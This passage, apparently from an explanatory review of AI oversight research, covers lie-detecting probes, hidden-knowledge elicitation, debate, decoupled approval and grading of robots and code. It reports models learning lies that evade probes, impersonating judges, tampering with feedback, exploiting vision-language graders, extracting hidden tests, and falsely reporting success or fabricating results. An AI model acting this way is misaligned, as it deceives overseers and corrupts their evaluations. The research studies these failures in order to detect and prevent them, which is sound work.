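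ACE benefited from the researchers' knowledge of the data. They assumed that the two classifiers should disagree on at least 10% of the untrusted examples, about the true share of fakes. They also knew that tampering happened only when the real outcome was bad, so wherever the classifiers disagreed, the one that answered "no" had to be tracking the diamond. An overseer of a real vault would have to guess the share of fakes, and tampering might also happen when the real outcome is good.

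### Alice, Bob and the right answer

The second group of experiments tests whether a model's activations still contain the right answer when its output is wrong. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. For example, when the prompt contained Bob, the model was trained to judge a sum correct if its first digit was one too high. They trained a quirky model for each combination of eight base models and 12 sets of questions, 96 in total.

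Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. This reproduces the choice between the two reporters, because a probe that fits Alice's answers may have learned to track either the truth or the model's upcoming answer. Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked the output. The researchers therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe worked nearly as well as at its best layer. Choosing a layer this way requires no labels from Bob's prompts.

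The best probe closed 89% of the gap between a probe that follows Bob's errors and one that follows the truth. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. These probes had an average AUROC of 0.79, closing 75% of the gap between a probe trained on Bob's own answers (0.53) and one trained with correct labels on Alice's prompts (0.87).

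Results varied widely around this average. The same type of probe recovered 92% of the gap on the sentiment of reviews but only 40% on science questions. Methods that need no labels did worse. One of them looks for a direction in the activations that assigns opposite truth values to a statement and its negation. It recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions and 15% when used as its inventors intended, with training on all the questions.

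Mallen and colleagues also tried a simple form of mechanistic anomaly detection. They recorded the outputs of the probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then flagged prompts that gave an unusual pattern. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95 on average. EleutherAI, a research group involved in the work, later reported a figure close to 0.99 where the models had become strongly quirky. The detector did worse on the three sets of questions where the model's behaviour hardly differed between the names, which suggests that it was partly detecting the change in how the model answered, and not only the name Bob.

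These results are encouraging about the simplest worry, that a model's false answer might erase the true one. They are weaker evidence about a predictor like the SmartVault's. Half of a quirky model's training rewarded it for giving the right answer in words that people use, which put pressure on it to keep that answer in an accessible form. Training a model only to predict camera images creates no such pressure, so the model may represent the diamond in a way that no simple probe can find.

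### Secrets, and what planting them leaves behind

A probe that tests whether a given statement is true is of little use to an overseer who does not know which statement to test. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) studied the more open-ended problem of finding out what a model is hiding. They trained some models to give hints about a secret word, others to obey an encoded instruction, and others to tailor their advice to the user's gender. All of the models denied or withheld what they knew when asked directly. A smaller model, acting as auditor, tried to guess the secret with or without various tools.

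Methods that relied only on the text given to the model raised the auditor's success rate above 90% for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. They were much weaker for the secret word, because training had suppressed that word. Methods that read the model's activations usually helped too, but less. A model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, and when it does, the secret may not appear in its activations. The timing of a probe may therefore matter as much to an overseer as the probe's quality.

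An earlier draft of the same paper reported much better results from reading activations in the secret-word models. The researchers had trained those models only on conversations about the secret, which biased the activations towards it whatever the topic. When they added ten times as many unrelated conversations, most of that advantage disappeared. Other experiments with planted knowledge could contain similar artefacts, and a secret that a model learned gradually during ordinary training might show up much more weakly in its activations.

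*Seamless Deception* (Ashok, Armstrong and May, 2026) provides more evidence that the method of planting matters. The researchers made models conceal what they knew about a topic such as athletes or wars, either by training them further or by instructing them in the prompt. They then asked the models for short stories on unrelated subjects and trained a classifier to tell from the stories alone whether a model was concealing something. It was about 98% accurate on models trained to conceal and 63% accurate on models instructed to. Ten graduate students scored 70% and 64% on the same two kinds of model. The trained models wrote less fluent and more repetitive prose, so the classifier may have been detecting damage from the training.

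When models with 70 billion parameters or more, including GPT-4 and GPT-5, were told to conceal knowledge, the classifier did no better than guessing, even after training on stories from the model under test. A larger classifier did not help. Ashok and colleagues conclude that larger models conceal knowledge better. A less worrying explanation is that a large model can follow an instruction about athletes without letting it affect a story about something else, so the story contains nothing to detect. Either way, an auditor who sees only unrelated output can't rely on a general "concealing" style to detect concealment.

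*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) uses the model's activations to detect hidden knowledge. It adapts a police technique in which an examiner reads out the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and watches for a stronger reaction to it. Dingeto gives the model questions with their possible answers. He starts with questions the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, and computes the average difference between the activations for the right option and those for the wrong ones. This difference gives a direction. On a new question, the method treats the option whose activations lie furthest in that direction as the one the model recognises.

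When eight models followed an instruction to answer falsely, the method identified the concealed answer 70% to 87% of the time. On questions whose answers the models did not know, it picked the right option 28% to 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Adding the direction to the activations for a wrong option made one model choose that option in 19% of cases, compared with 0.5% for random directions. The model therefore seems to use this information when it answers.

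The method can also help distinguish hiding from forgetting. It still found the answers in models trained to underperform, but after developers removed the knowledge with "unlearning" methods, its success fell to the level seen on questions the models didn't know the answers to. Detecting concealment without knowing the right answers was harder. Dingeto's detector scored between 0.72 and 0.89 on three models trained or altered to hide what they knew, and it needed a copy of each model from before the change. The main tests also included the true answer among the options, but an overseer may not think of it.

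Training can also make a model report its own behaviour. A 2026 method from Anthropic gets models to report behaviours that researchers have planted in them, and it got the best results so far on a benchmark of 56 such models. For example, a model that played down safety problems when giving advice about cars would say so when asked about unsafe behaviour. The method worked on kinds of behaviour and training quite different from those used to develop it, and it worked better on larger models. But researchers had planted all of these behaviours deliberately, so the results don't show whether the method would detect behaviours that arose unintentionally.

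### Telling a lie from an honest denial

Early results on lies and sabotage came from narrow tests. Anthropic reported in 2024 that simple probes could detect when a model with a planted trigger was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99. The probes needed as little as one pair of contrasting examples. Later work suggested that different kinds of deception may look different inside a model, so a probe that works on one might miss another.

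Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, therefore assembled 163,016 labelled transcripts from 28 sources and trained larger probes that combine information from many layers and words. The probes are meant to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model itself believes to be false. This is close to Friedl and colleagues' definition of dishonesty, and it excludes honest mistakes. Even a perfect lie detector would therefore miss false reports that the AI believed to be true.

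In nearly all the training data, the transcript shows whether a statement is false. The more important test is whether the probes work when the transcript doesn't show this. Hollinsworth and colleagues took two models that give identical denials of having a certain hidden goal. One had learned the goal in training, so its denial is a lie, while the other's is honest. A detector that reads only the text could not tell the two apart. The best probe did so with an AUROC of 0.995, and at a threshold set in advance it caught 94% of the lies while wrongly flagging 3% of the honest denials. Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective in this setting earlier in 2026, so the larger dataset and probes seem to have made a real difference.

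Whether a 3% false-alarm rate is low enough depends on how common lies are. If 100 of 100,000 denials were lies, a detector with these rates would raise 94 correct alarms and about 3,000 false ones. An overseer could use the alarms to decide which cases to investigate, but would be unwise to treat each one as proof of a lie.

The probes also did well on AI agents instructed to carry out a hidden side task during ordinary work. On one set of scenarios, the best probe scored 0.987 and cost a small fraction as much to run as the best language model reading the agent's actions, which scored 0.977. The comparison slightly favours the probe, because the language models could not see the agent's instructions, while the agent's activations may carry traces of them. Unlike Ashok and colleagues' text classifiers, the probes improved with the size of the model they monitored.

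When pressured, several widely used models give false answers about politically sensitive topics, although their answers to neutral questions show that they have the correct information. The probes detected these lies too. This is one of the few results on falsehoods that arose from a developer's ordinary training rather than from the researchers' own work. Most of the dataset is still artificial, and few of its transcripts include the long reasoning that current models produce before they answer.

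### Training against the detector

AUROC measures a detector's performance on randomly chosen pairs of cases, but an actor that searches for high scores can find fakes that the detector misses, even if they are rare. Roger and colleagues used fakes that were fixed in advance, and they list the lack of pressure to evade detection as a limitation. The other experiments described so far also lack this pressure.

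*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) uses the detector during training. Its dataset has 65,000 situations in which an assistant can answer truthfully or lie. In one, the assistant knows that an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened. Cundy and Gleave trained a probe on 5% of the data and used it to help label the rest. A truthful answer scored 1, a lie the probe caught scored −1, and a lie it missed scored 2, because the simulated evaluators preferred lies they did not notice.

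If the probe catches a share t of the lies, a randomly chosen lie is worth 2 − 3t on average. Telling the truth is therefore better than lying at random once the probe catches more than a third of the lies, but the models did not lie at random.

| Training method | Share of lies the probe caught during labelling | Share of the trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 95% | 8% |
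| Reinforcement learning | 57% | 93% |
| Learning from fixed pairs of answers | 82% | 15% |

In the second row, a random lie is worth about 0.3 and the truth is worth 1, yet the model lied almost every time. Reinforcement learning let it try many answers, and it settled on the kinds of lies the probe missed. In these experiments, lying became the usual behaviour when the probe caught less than about 70% to 75% of lies. Models trained on fixed pairs of answers could not explore this way, and they lied less than 25% of the time with realistic probes.

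The amount of lying also depended on how strongly training penalized the model for moving away from an honest starting model. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, while a weak one left about 90% of answers as undetected lies. With the weakest penalty, the model began every answer with the same cautious phrase, which apparently kept the probe from flagging the answer, whatever followed. Cundy and Gleave doubt that developers of the most capable models could use a strong penalty, since training for reasoning now uses increasingly weak ones.

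The experiment made the overseer's task easier because the probe always read the activations of the original model, not those of the model in training, so the trained model could evade it only by choosing different words. A probe that reads the trained model's own activations could also fail because those activations change. Dingeto cites an attack by Bailey and colleagues that altered a model's activations until probes detected none of its harmful behaviour, which continued. Dingeto also accepts that a model trained to hide its recognition could defeat the lie-detector test.

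Cundy and Gleave recommend using probes that catch more than 90% of lies and keeping another detector out of training to check for evasion. Many of their deceptive model's answers still had unusually high lie scores, just below the threshold, so a lower threshold would have caught them but raised more false alarms. A detector kept out of training stays independent only if developers rarely act on its results, because discarding every model it catches and training another amounts to searching for a model that passes.

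## Can independent feedback and AI assistants check what the overseer cannot?

A detector kept out of training is useful because the actor has had no chance to learn its weaknesses. The same is true of instruments. In the apricot kitchen, the designers could train the actor on camera pictures and hide a scale under the plate. If the actor then held a photograph in front of the lens, the scale would show that the plate was empty.

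### Hidden sensors

The scale would not detect a wax apricot of the right weight, but an actor that does not know about the scale has no reason to match the weight.

This advantage shrinks each time the designers act on the scale's readings, as it does with a detector kept out of training. Suppose every actor they train fakes the picture, and 5% of these fakes also pass the scale's check by chance. If the designers discard each actor that fails the check and train another, the chance that at least one of the first 20 passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

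Hidden sensors could also improve the labels used to train a reporter for the SmartVault, but the reporter could learn to predict what people would conclude from all the readings, including the hidden ones. It could do this without a exact list of the sensors, by predicting the readings of any sensor that might exist. Searching for plans that satisfy this reporter would favour plans that fool the hidden sensors as well.

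One response is to collect all the training data before installing the new sensors and to remove any mention of the sensors from it. That would stop an AI from learning where a particular microphone is, but an AI that knows much about modern life would probably still know that people can build microphones.

Another idea is to train the AI to predict what a sensor would show at any position, then ask it about positions that have no sensor. But every training example would come from a real sensor, so if the AI can tell which sensors exist, training does not determine how it answers about hypothetical ones. And if the AI tampers with every camera it finds, the accurate answer to "What would a camera here show?" may be a faked picture, because the AI would have tampered with that camera too.

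The overseer could also run new experiments after the actor has finished. An AI that proposes experiments might propose one that creates false signs of tampering, so the overseer would have to look for tampering that is unusually quick to expose. Suppose anyone can stage a false alarm in 100 steps, and tampering that took the actor 10N + 100 steps takes N steps to expose. Tampering that took 200 steps then stands out, because exposing it takes only 10. Tampering that took 1,600 steps takes 150 to expose, which is more than a false alarm requires. The most thorough tampering would therefore look no more suspicious than honest work.

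All these counterexamples require an AI that can model its overseer's instruments well, so hidden sensors may still expose the tampering of simpler ones.

### Judging an action the agent did not take

Decoupled feedback prevents the action being judged from influencing the judgement. In Everitt and colleagues' version, an agent could learn about one state while in another. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues built the idea into standard training algorithms in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020).

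Their agents are approval-directed, like those Demski discussed, and the supervisor considers an action's long-term effects when judging it. In the simplest version, the supervisor scores each action before the agent carries it out, so the action can't change its own score, but someone would have to be available to do this at every step.

Decoupled approval removes the wait. In each state s, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy π. It carries out the first, a, and asks the supervisor about the second, k. The supervisor's true approval of k is δ(s, k), but the feedback may change on its way to the agent by an amount c that depends on the state s′ that follows a. The agent receives

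d = δ(s, k) + c(s′)

and updates the parameters θ of its policy:

θ ← θ + α d ∇ log π(k | s).

Here α sets the size of the update, and ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction of change that makes k more likely. The higher the feedback on k, the more the update favours k. If k were always the same as a, this would be an ordinary training algorithm.

For example, suppose an agent is equally likely to fetch an apricot or press a button that adds 10 to the next score it receives. Fetching has an approval of 1, and pressing the button has an approval of 0. In ordinary training, fetching scores 1 and pressing the button scores 10, so the agent learns to press the button. With decoupling, the agent presses the button during half of all queries, whichever action the query is about, so the button adds 5 to the average score for each action. Queries about fetching then average 6 and queries about the button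 average 5, which preserves the true difference of 1. Uesato and colleagues prove that the average update is the same as it would be without corruption.

They tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. An episode counts as tampering if the feedback the agent receives ever differs from the true feedback by more than 10.

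| Training signal | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that the agent cannot affect | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval without planning ahead. Agents trained this way tampered when they came across the blocks but did not go looking for them. Decoupling reduced tampering further, to the rate of an agent that gained nothing from tampering. With a second learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% of episodes to 12%. The tampering detector had caught every case when tested on an agent trained without it, but the agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of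 episodes.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the feedback whatever the query is about. This fails if an action raises the feedback for queries about itself. For example, a sales pitch might persuade the supervisor that sales pitches are good. Uesato and colleagues think the assumption is too strong for many real settings, although decoupling might still work if such actions are rare.

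They also assume that the approval is accurate. In the experiment, the approval came from a network trained on the true rewards. A human supervisor would have to predict the consequences of an action that nobody had taken. Decoupling therefore protects the supervisor's judgement on its way to the agent but does not make it more accurate. For example, a supervisor would reject the plan "put a wax apricot on the plate" but might approve the same plan written as 10,000 motor commands.

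### Assistants for the overseer

Informed oversight addresses this gap in knowledge. Taylor and colleagues describe it as training a system to take actions that help an intelligent overseer assess its performance accurately. Ideally, the overseer would know everything the system knows about how good a proposed action is. The article *Informed oversight* considers letting the overseer see the system's thought processes as well as its action. The overseer would then need to understand them, which brings back the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

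Recursive reward modelling, a proposal from 2018, builds up the overseer's abilities in stages. People first train assistants on tasks people can grade without help, such as checking whether two log files agree. They then grade harder work with those assistants' help, train better assistants on the resulting grades, and repeat. The method depends on people being able to judge the assistants' help more easily than the work itself. If an early assistant learns to overlook a certain kind of fraud, later assistants may learn to overlook it too, because they are trained on grades it helped produce.

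In debate, two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers, and a judge (a person or a weaker AI) picks the winner. Training rewards each debater for winning. The hope is that a false answer depends on a false claim, and that the opponent will point it out. The judge would then have to check only that claim, not the whole argument.

### Was the bridge inspected?

Suppose a company reports that its drone tested all 240 welds on a bridge with ultrasound. The overseer has the flight log and 240 files of readings but cannot interpret them. One AI assistant argues that the inspection took place as reported, and another argues that it did not.

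The second assistant points out that the drone recorded welds 113 to 160 in four minutes. According to the manual, each test takes 50 seconds, so 48 tests should have taken 40 minutes. The first assistant suggests that several drones were working at once. The second replies that all 48 files contain the same probe serial number. The overseer can now reject the report after doing one multiplication and checking a few files. This evidence was available from the start, but an overseer working alone might not have known where to look.

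Now suppose the company fakes the inspection more carefully. It flies the drone past every weld at the right speed and invents readings, so that the files look exactly as they would after a real inspection. The second assistant might know about the fraud, perhaps because it is a copy of the AI that invented the readings. But an assistant rewarded for winning would make the same accusation against an honest company, so the accusation alone gives the overseer no information. If the assistants can argue equally convincingly whether or not the company is honest, and the overseer can't check anything that would distinguish the two cases, the overseer will reach the same verdict in both.

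The assistants could still suggest collecting new evidence. If 48 of the 240 readings are false, a person who retests 10 random welds has about a 90% chance of picking at least one with a false reading. The new reading would expose the fraud if it differed enough from the invented one. Retesting would not work for an event that left no trace. If the question is whether an inspector looked for cracks in the paint last March, and workers have since stripped the paint, the assistants cannot recover what was there by arguing.

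### What debate experiments have found

Some early experiments gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see and let them quote from it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) compares this kind of debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI consultant argues for one answer. When a consultant shows no contrary evidence, the judge can't easily tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to quote evidence that a consultant would leave out. Most of the human judges' mistakes in debate happened because the debater on the correct side argued poorly, especially by choosing poor quotations.

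*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examines 24 debates in which an AI judge chose the wrong answer. On a set of logic problems, the judge's reasoning errors caused 11 of the 12 mistakes, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw correctly. A better judge could have used that information. On a set of general questions, the judge could not have avoided one of the 12 mistakes without verified information from outside the debate.

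In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people across five experiments to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. With a single consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change. Groups that combined their answers by weighted voting improved from 45.8% to 65.3%. Debate helped people, but they still got many of the questions wrong.

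AI judges had less consistent results. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop might be due to chance. Adding more AI judges did not significantly improve accuracy.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when an AI critic helps a weaker AI judge. A stronger model answered programming or logic problems, and a critic then agreed or disagreed with its answer. The judge's verdicts were better with debate than with consultancy in three of five model pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Most of the gain came because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

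In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims instead of checking them. An overseer could test for both problems before relying on a critic. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they have only five pairings.

These experiments did not train the debaters to win. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) compared training a model only to solve mathematics problems with training the same model both to solve problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker model's verdicts supplied the reward. If six of this judge's eight votes favoured the solution, the solver got a reward of 0.75 and the critic got 0.25.

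Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. Accuracy with a critic also stayed near its peak, which is more useful than the higher peak because an overseer without the correct answers would not know when to stop training.

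The critic also learned to exploit the judge when it could. In early tests without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing very long responses. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic produced fake quotations and false claims that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce debaters that exploit the judge unless the players are limited.

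In all three 2026 studies, the answer was known or could be worked out from what the judge saw. A flawed mathematical solution contains the error a critic needs to find, as the careless company's log did. The studies therefore support using assistants to interpret evidence, but they did not test what happens when the important fact is missing from that evidence.

### Errors that survive review

Even when the evidence exists, training on reviewers' approval can change which errors remain. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) apply this to plans for AI agents to take over research on making later AI systems safe. They argue that such agents could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if none is trying to sabotage the work.

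The argument concerns "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding whether a laboratory test of an AI's honesty shows how it will behave in use. Developers can't always find out by deploying the AI and watching it, because a failure might do serious harm. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* calls such tasks "unsafe to verify".

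To see how review can concentrate errors, suppose that 1,000 research reports contain 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones. Reviewers would catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. Suppose also that training removes every kind of error they catch and leaves the others unchanged.

| Round of review | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Share that reviewers catch |
|---|---|---|---|
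| First | 90 | 10 | 82% |
| Second | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| Third | 0.9 | 8.1 | 18% |

The reports improve, as the number of errors falls from 100 to 9. But by the third round, reviewers find fewer than two errors and miss more than seven, so the reports look better than they are. Training could make this worse by rewarding new errors that look convincing, or it could help if correcting obvious errors also taught the agent to avoid subtle ones.

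Bowkis and colleagues add that AI agents may make mistakes no human would make, which reviewers may not think to look for. The agents may also produce more work than people can review carefully. Some current errors are easy to spot. For example, GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of cases when given impossible coding tasks. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to become harder to catch as tasks become harder to check.

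A safety assessment can also be wrong even when every study it uses is sound on its own terms. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous AI. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in 10 million. But if there is a 5% chance that a shared assumption is false and makes all ten miss it, the chance is at least one in 20. Agents that share training data and methods are likely to share assumptions.

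Adding more AI judges helps little when they tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 in panels of copies of the same Qwen3 model, where 1 would mean that the copies always make the same mistakes. By a standard statistical formula, nine votes with a correlation of 0.95 are worth about 1.05 independent votes. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

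Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing forms of debate or recursive reward modelling solve this problem. These methods break a hard question into smaller ones, but some of those still require difficult judgements. In debate, the judge can reject a chain of deductions because one step is false. But a safety assessment combines many uncertain results, and someone has to judge how far their errors overlap.

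*Can we safely automate alignment research* takes a more hopeful view of automated research, arguing that much experimental work on alignment resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) provides some evidence for this. AI agents found ways to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in AI models, and their best method for reducing deception beat ideas from experienced researchers. But benchmarks or automated audits could measure all ten behaviours, and the paper cautions that the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

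Others reply that readers will know AI-generated research contains hidden errors and will trust it less. Millions of AI-generated papers might then shift readers' views only as much as thousands of human papers would, so the main harm would be lost productivity rather than false confidence. This seems plausible if readers know roughly how often the papers are wrong. It is less reassuring if they must estimate the error rate from the errors reviewers catch, as in the third round of the example.

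Bowkis and colleagues suggest measuring the problem on tasks where the experimenters have access to the truth. Non-experts could use AI assistants to judge work that experts can grade reliably, or agents could work on finished research projects whose results were published after the agents' training data ended. A second team could plant errors in a collection of papers to see which ones reviewers and their assistants miss.

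## How are real-world outcomes graded in current systems?

In robotics, researchers can measure a grader's mistakes directly by using a simulator, which records where every object is. The grader scores a simulated attempt from camera images, and researchers compare its verdict with the simulator's record. With a physical robot, a person usually has to supply the correct verdict.

### Judging a robot from its camera

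The simplest method is for people to watch each attempt and label it. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) describes recent evaluations that do this, including one in which an operator beside the robot scores each attempt as successful, suboptimal or failed. But labelling is slow, and researchers typically compare policies on only 20 to 30 real attempts. If a policy succeeds 60% of the time, its score on 25 attempts could easily be from 40% to 80%, which is too imprecise to separate two similar policies.

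Training needs far more grades than people can supply, so researchers often train a success classifier, a network that labels a recorded attempt as a success or failure. *GroundedDream* (2026) uses one to reward a robot policy for "imagined" attempts generated by a learned model of the world. The classifier correctly labeled 468 of 500 recordings from a simulator. It accepted 24 of the 224 failures (11%) but rejected only 8 of the 276 successes (3%), so its errors made the policy look better than it was. The researchers measured the final policy's success rate by running it, without using the classifier, so the classifier's errors could make training worse but could not directly inflate the published rate.

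A classifier of this kind needs labelled examples of its task, but a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, can judge a task it has never seen. Engineers show it the instruction and the recording and ask whether the robot succeeded. Navasardyan and colleagues tested 13 such judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge recognises. Guessing scores 0.5, and the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. Models built to detect robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

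The judges did very well when an object's movement showed whether the task had succeeded. They did little better than guessing when success depended on contact, and none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks of this kind. A peg that stops just short of its hole can look much like one that has gone in. When the evidence was ambiguous, the judges tended to answer "success". More time to reason did not correct this, and their wrong answers tended to come with longer reasoning. Cropping the recording to the part that decided the outcome raised the best judge's score by about two points, presumably because the judge could make better use of detail that was already there.

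Some grading mistakes are obvious to a person. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey still hanging above the towel it belonged on, and 2 out of 5 to a successful attempt to open a drawer. *VLAW* (2026) reports that a judge was too optimistic when asked for a plain yes or no. Counting an attempt as a success only when the judge gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced false successes.

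### Opening the wrong drawer

These tests measure a judge's errors on existing attempts, but a policy in training can learn to trigger those errors. *SOLE-R1* (2026) compared the success that judges perceived with the true success of robots trained on their scores. When general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini supplied the reward, the usual failure was high perceived success with low true success. When the paper's own specialised judge failed, it was more often because its scores were too flat or noisy to learn from. An overseer can deal with that fault more easily, because they can see from the low scores that training has not worked.

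In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a fault that is harder to notice. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a vision-language model that estimates the probability of success from eight frames of an attempt. The arm got better at opening the middle drawer, but it opened the upper drawer by mistake much more often. The researchers then ran the trained policies on a physical robot, with 120 attempts in each condition.

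| Reward used in training | Simulator: right drawer | Simulator: wrong drawer | Physical robot: right drawer | Physical robot: wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17% | 14% | 11% | 8% |
| Robometer | 27% | 25% | 18% | 24% |
| The simulator's record of the task | 31% | 16% | 20% | 10% |
| Robometer, with other objects put back | 31% | 16% | 18% | 11% |

A team that checked only whether success was rising would have been satisfied with the second row. The judge would also have passed the usual accuracy test, since its AUROC for telling successes from failures on the starting policy's attempts was 0.85. But its AUROC for telling successes from wrong-drawer failures was 0.54, little better than guessing. The overall AUROC was still high because wrong-drawer failures made up only about 17% of all failures, and the judge's AUROC for the other failures was about 0.91.

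The increase happens because opening the wrong drawer looks like progress, while most other failures look like failures. If training penalises a policy for moving away from its starting behaviour, the frequency of each outcome under the best policy is its starting frequency multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the frequencies add up to 100%. Here r is the outcome's score and β is the strength of the penalty. If the judge gives 0.6 for opening either drawer and 0.1 for anything else, and β is 0.5, a policy that starts with 17% successes, 14% wrong drawers and 69% other failures ends with about 30%, 25% and 45%. The wrong drawer would become more common even if the judge scored it slightly below the right one.

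An outcome becomes more common if it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace. Luo and colleagues used this rule to make predictions about a second task, in which a robot had to stack a red cube rather than a decoy. Before training, they predicted that the robot would exploit the judge in only one of three cube arrangements. Training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% of attempts in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

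The last row of the table shows their repair. The simulator redrew each recording with all objects not mentioned in the instruction returned to their original places, and Robometer scored the redrawn version. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer then appeared to have done nothing. This method needs no human labels, but it needs a system that can tell where the objects were and redraw them accurately. It also would not have helped with the simulated hand of 2017, which appeared to grasp the right object but did not.

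### Tests, rubrics and AI judges

Software is easier to grade because another program can run it. Engineers write tests that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones, and the grade depends on how many tests the code passes. These tests measure what the code does rather than how it looks, but only for the inputs they include. An agent that can run programs may also be able to find the tests or the answers on the computer it uses.

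Cheating made one model, GPT-5.6, very hard to measure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve to the model's chance of success. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The test includes more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

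METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task prohibited. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate of the model's ability depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

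| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

A grader that looked only at the final score would have produced the figure in the last row, which is about 24 times the figure in the first. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also warned that a test's prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

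An agent can falsely report success even when it leaves the tests alone. GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time on impossible coding tasks, where any report of success had to be wrong. On ordinary tasks, an overseer can't tell whether a report is false without inspecting the work. In its system card for GPT-5.6, quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges cases in which the model cheated on tasks and made up research results.

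Made-up results are a particular problem for rubrics, which developers use when no test can settle the grade. A rubric lists criteria and the points each is worth, and a person or an AI judge decides which criteria the work meets. A rubric for a research report might give two points for a clear question, two for stating the sample size, three for suitable statistics and three for a conclusion that follows from the results. A report based on invented data could get all ten. A criterion requiring genuine data would not help a judge who sees only the report, but letting the judge open the raw files or repeat the analysis might.

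A model can also learn to manipulate its judge. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment with debate training, a model without a critic learned to include text that impersonated its judge. A rubric makes verdicts more consistent and specifies what the judge should look for, but an agent trained against it also learns which features earn points.

### Progress on work that is hard to score

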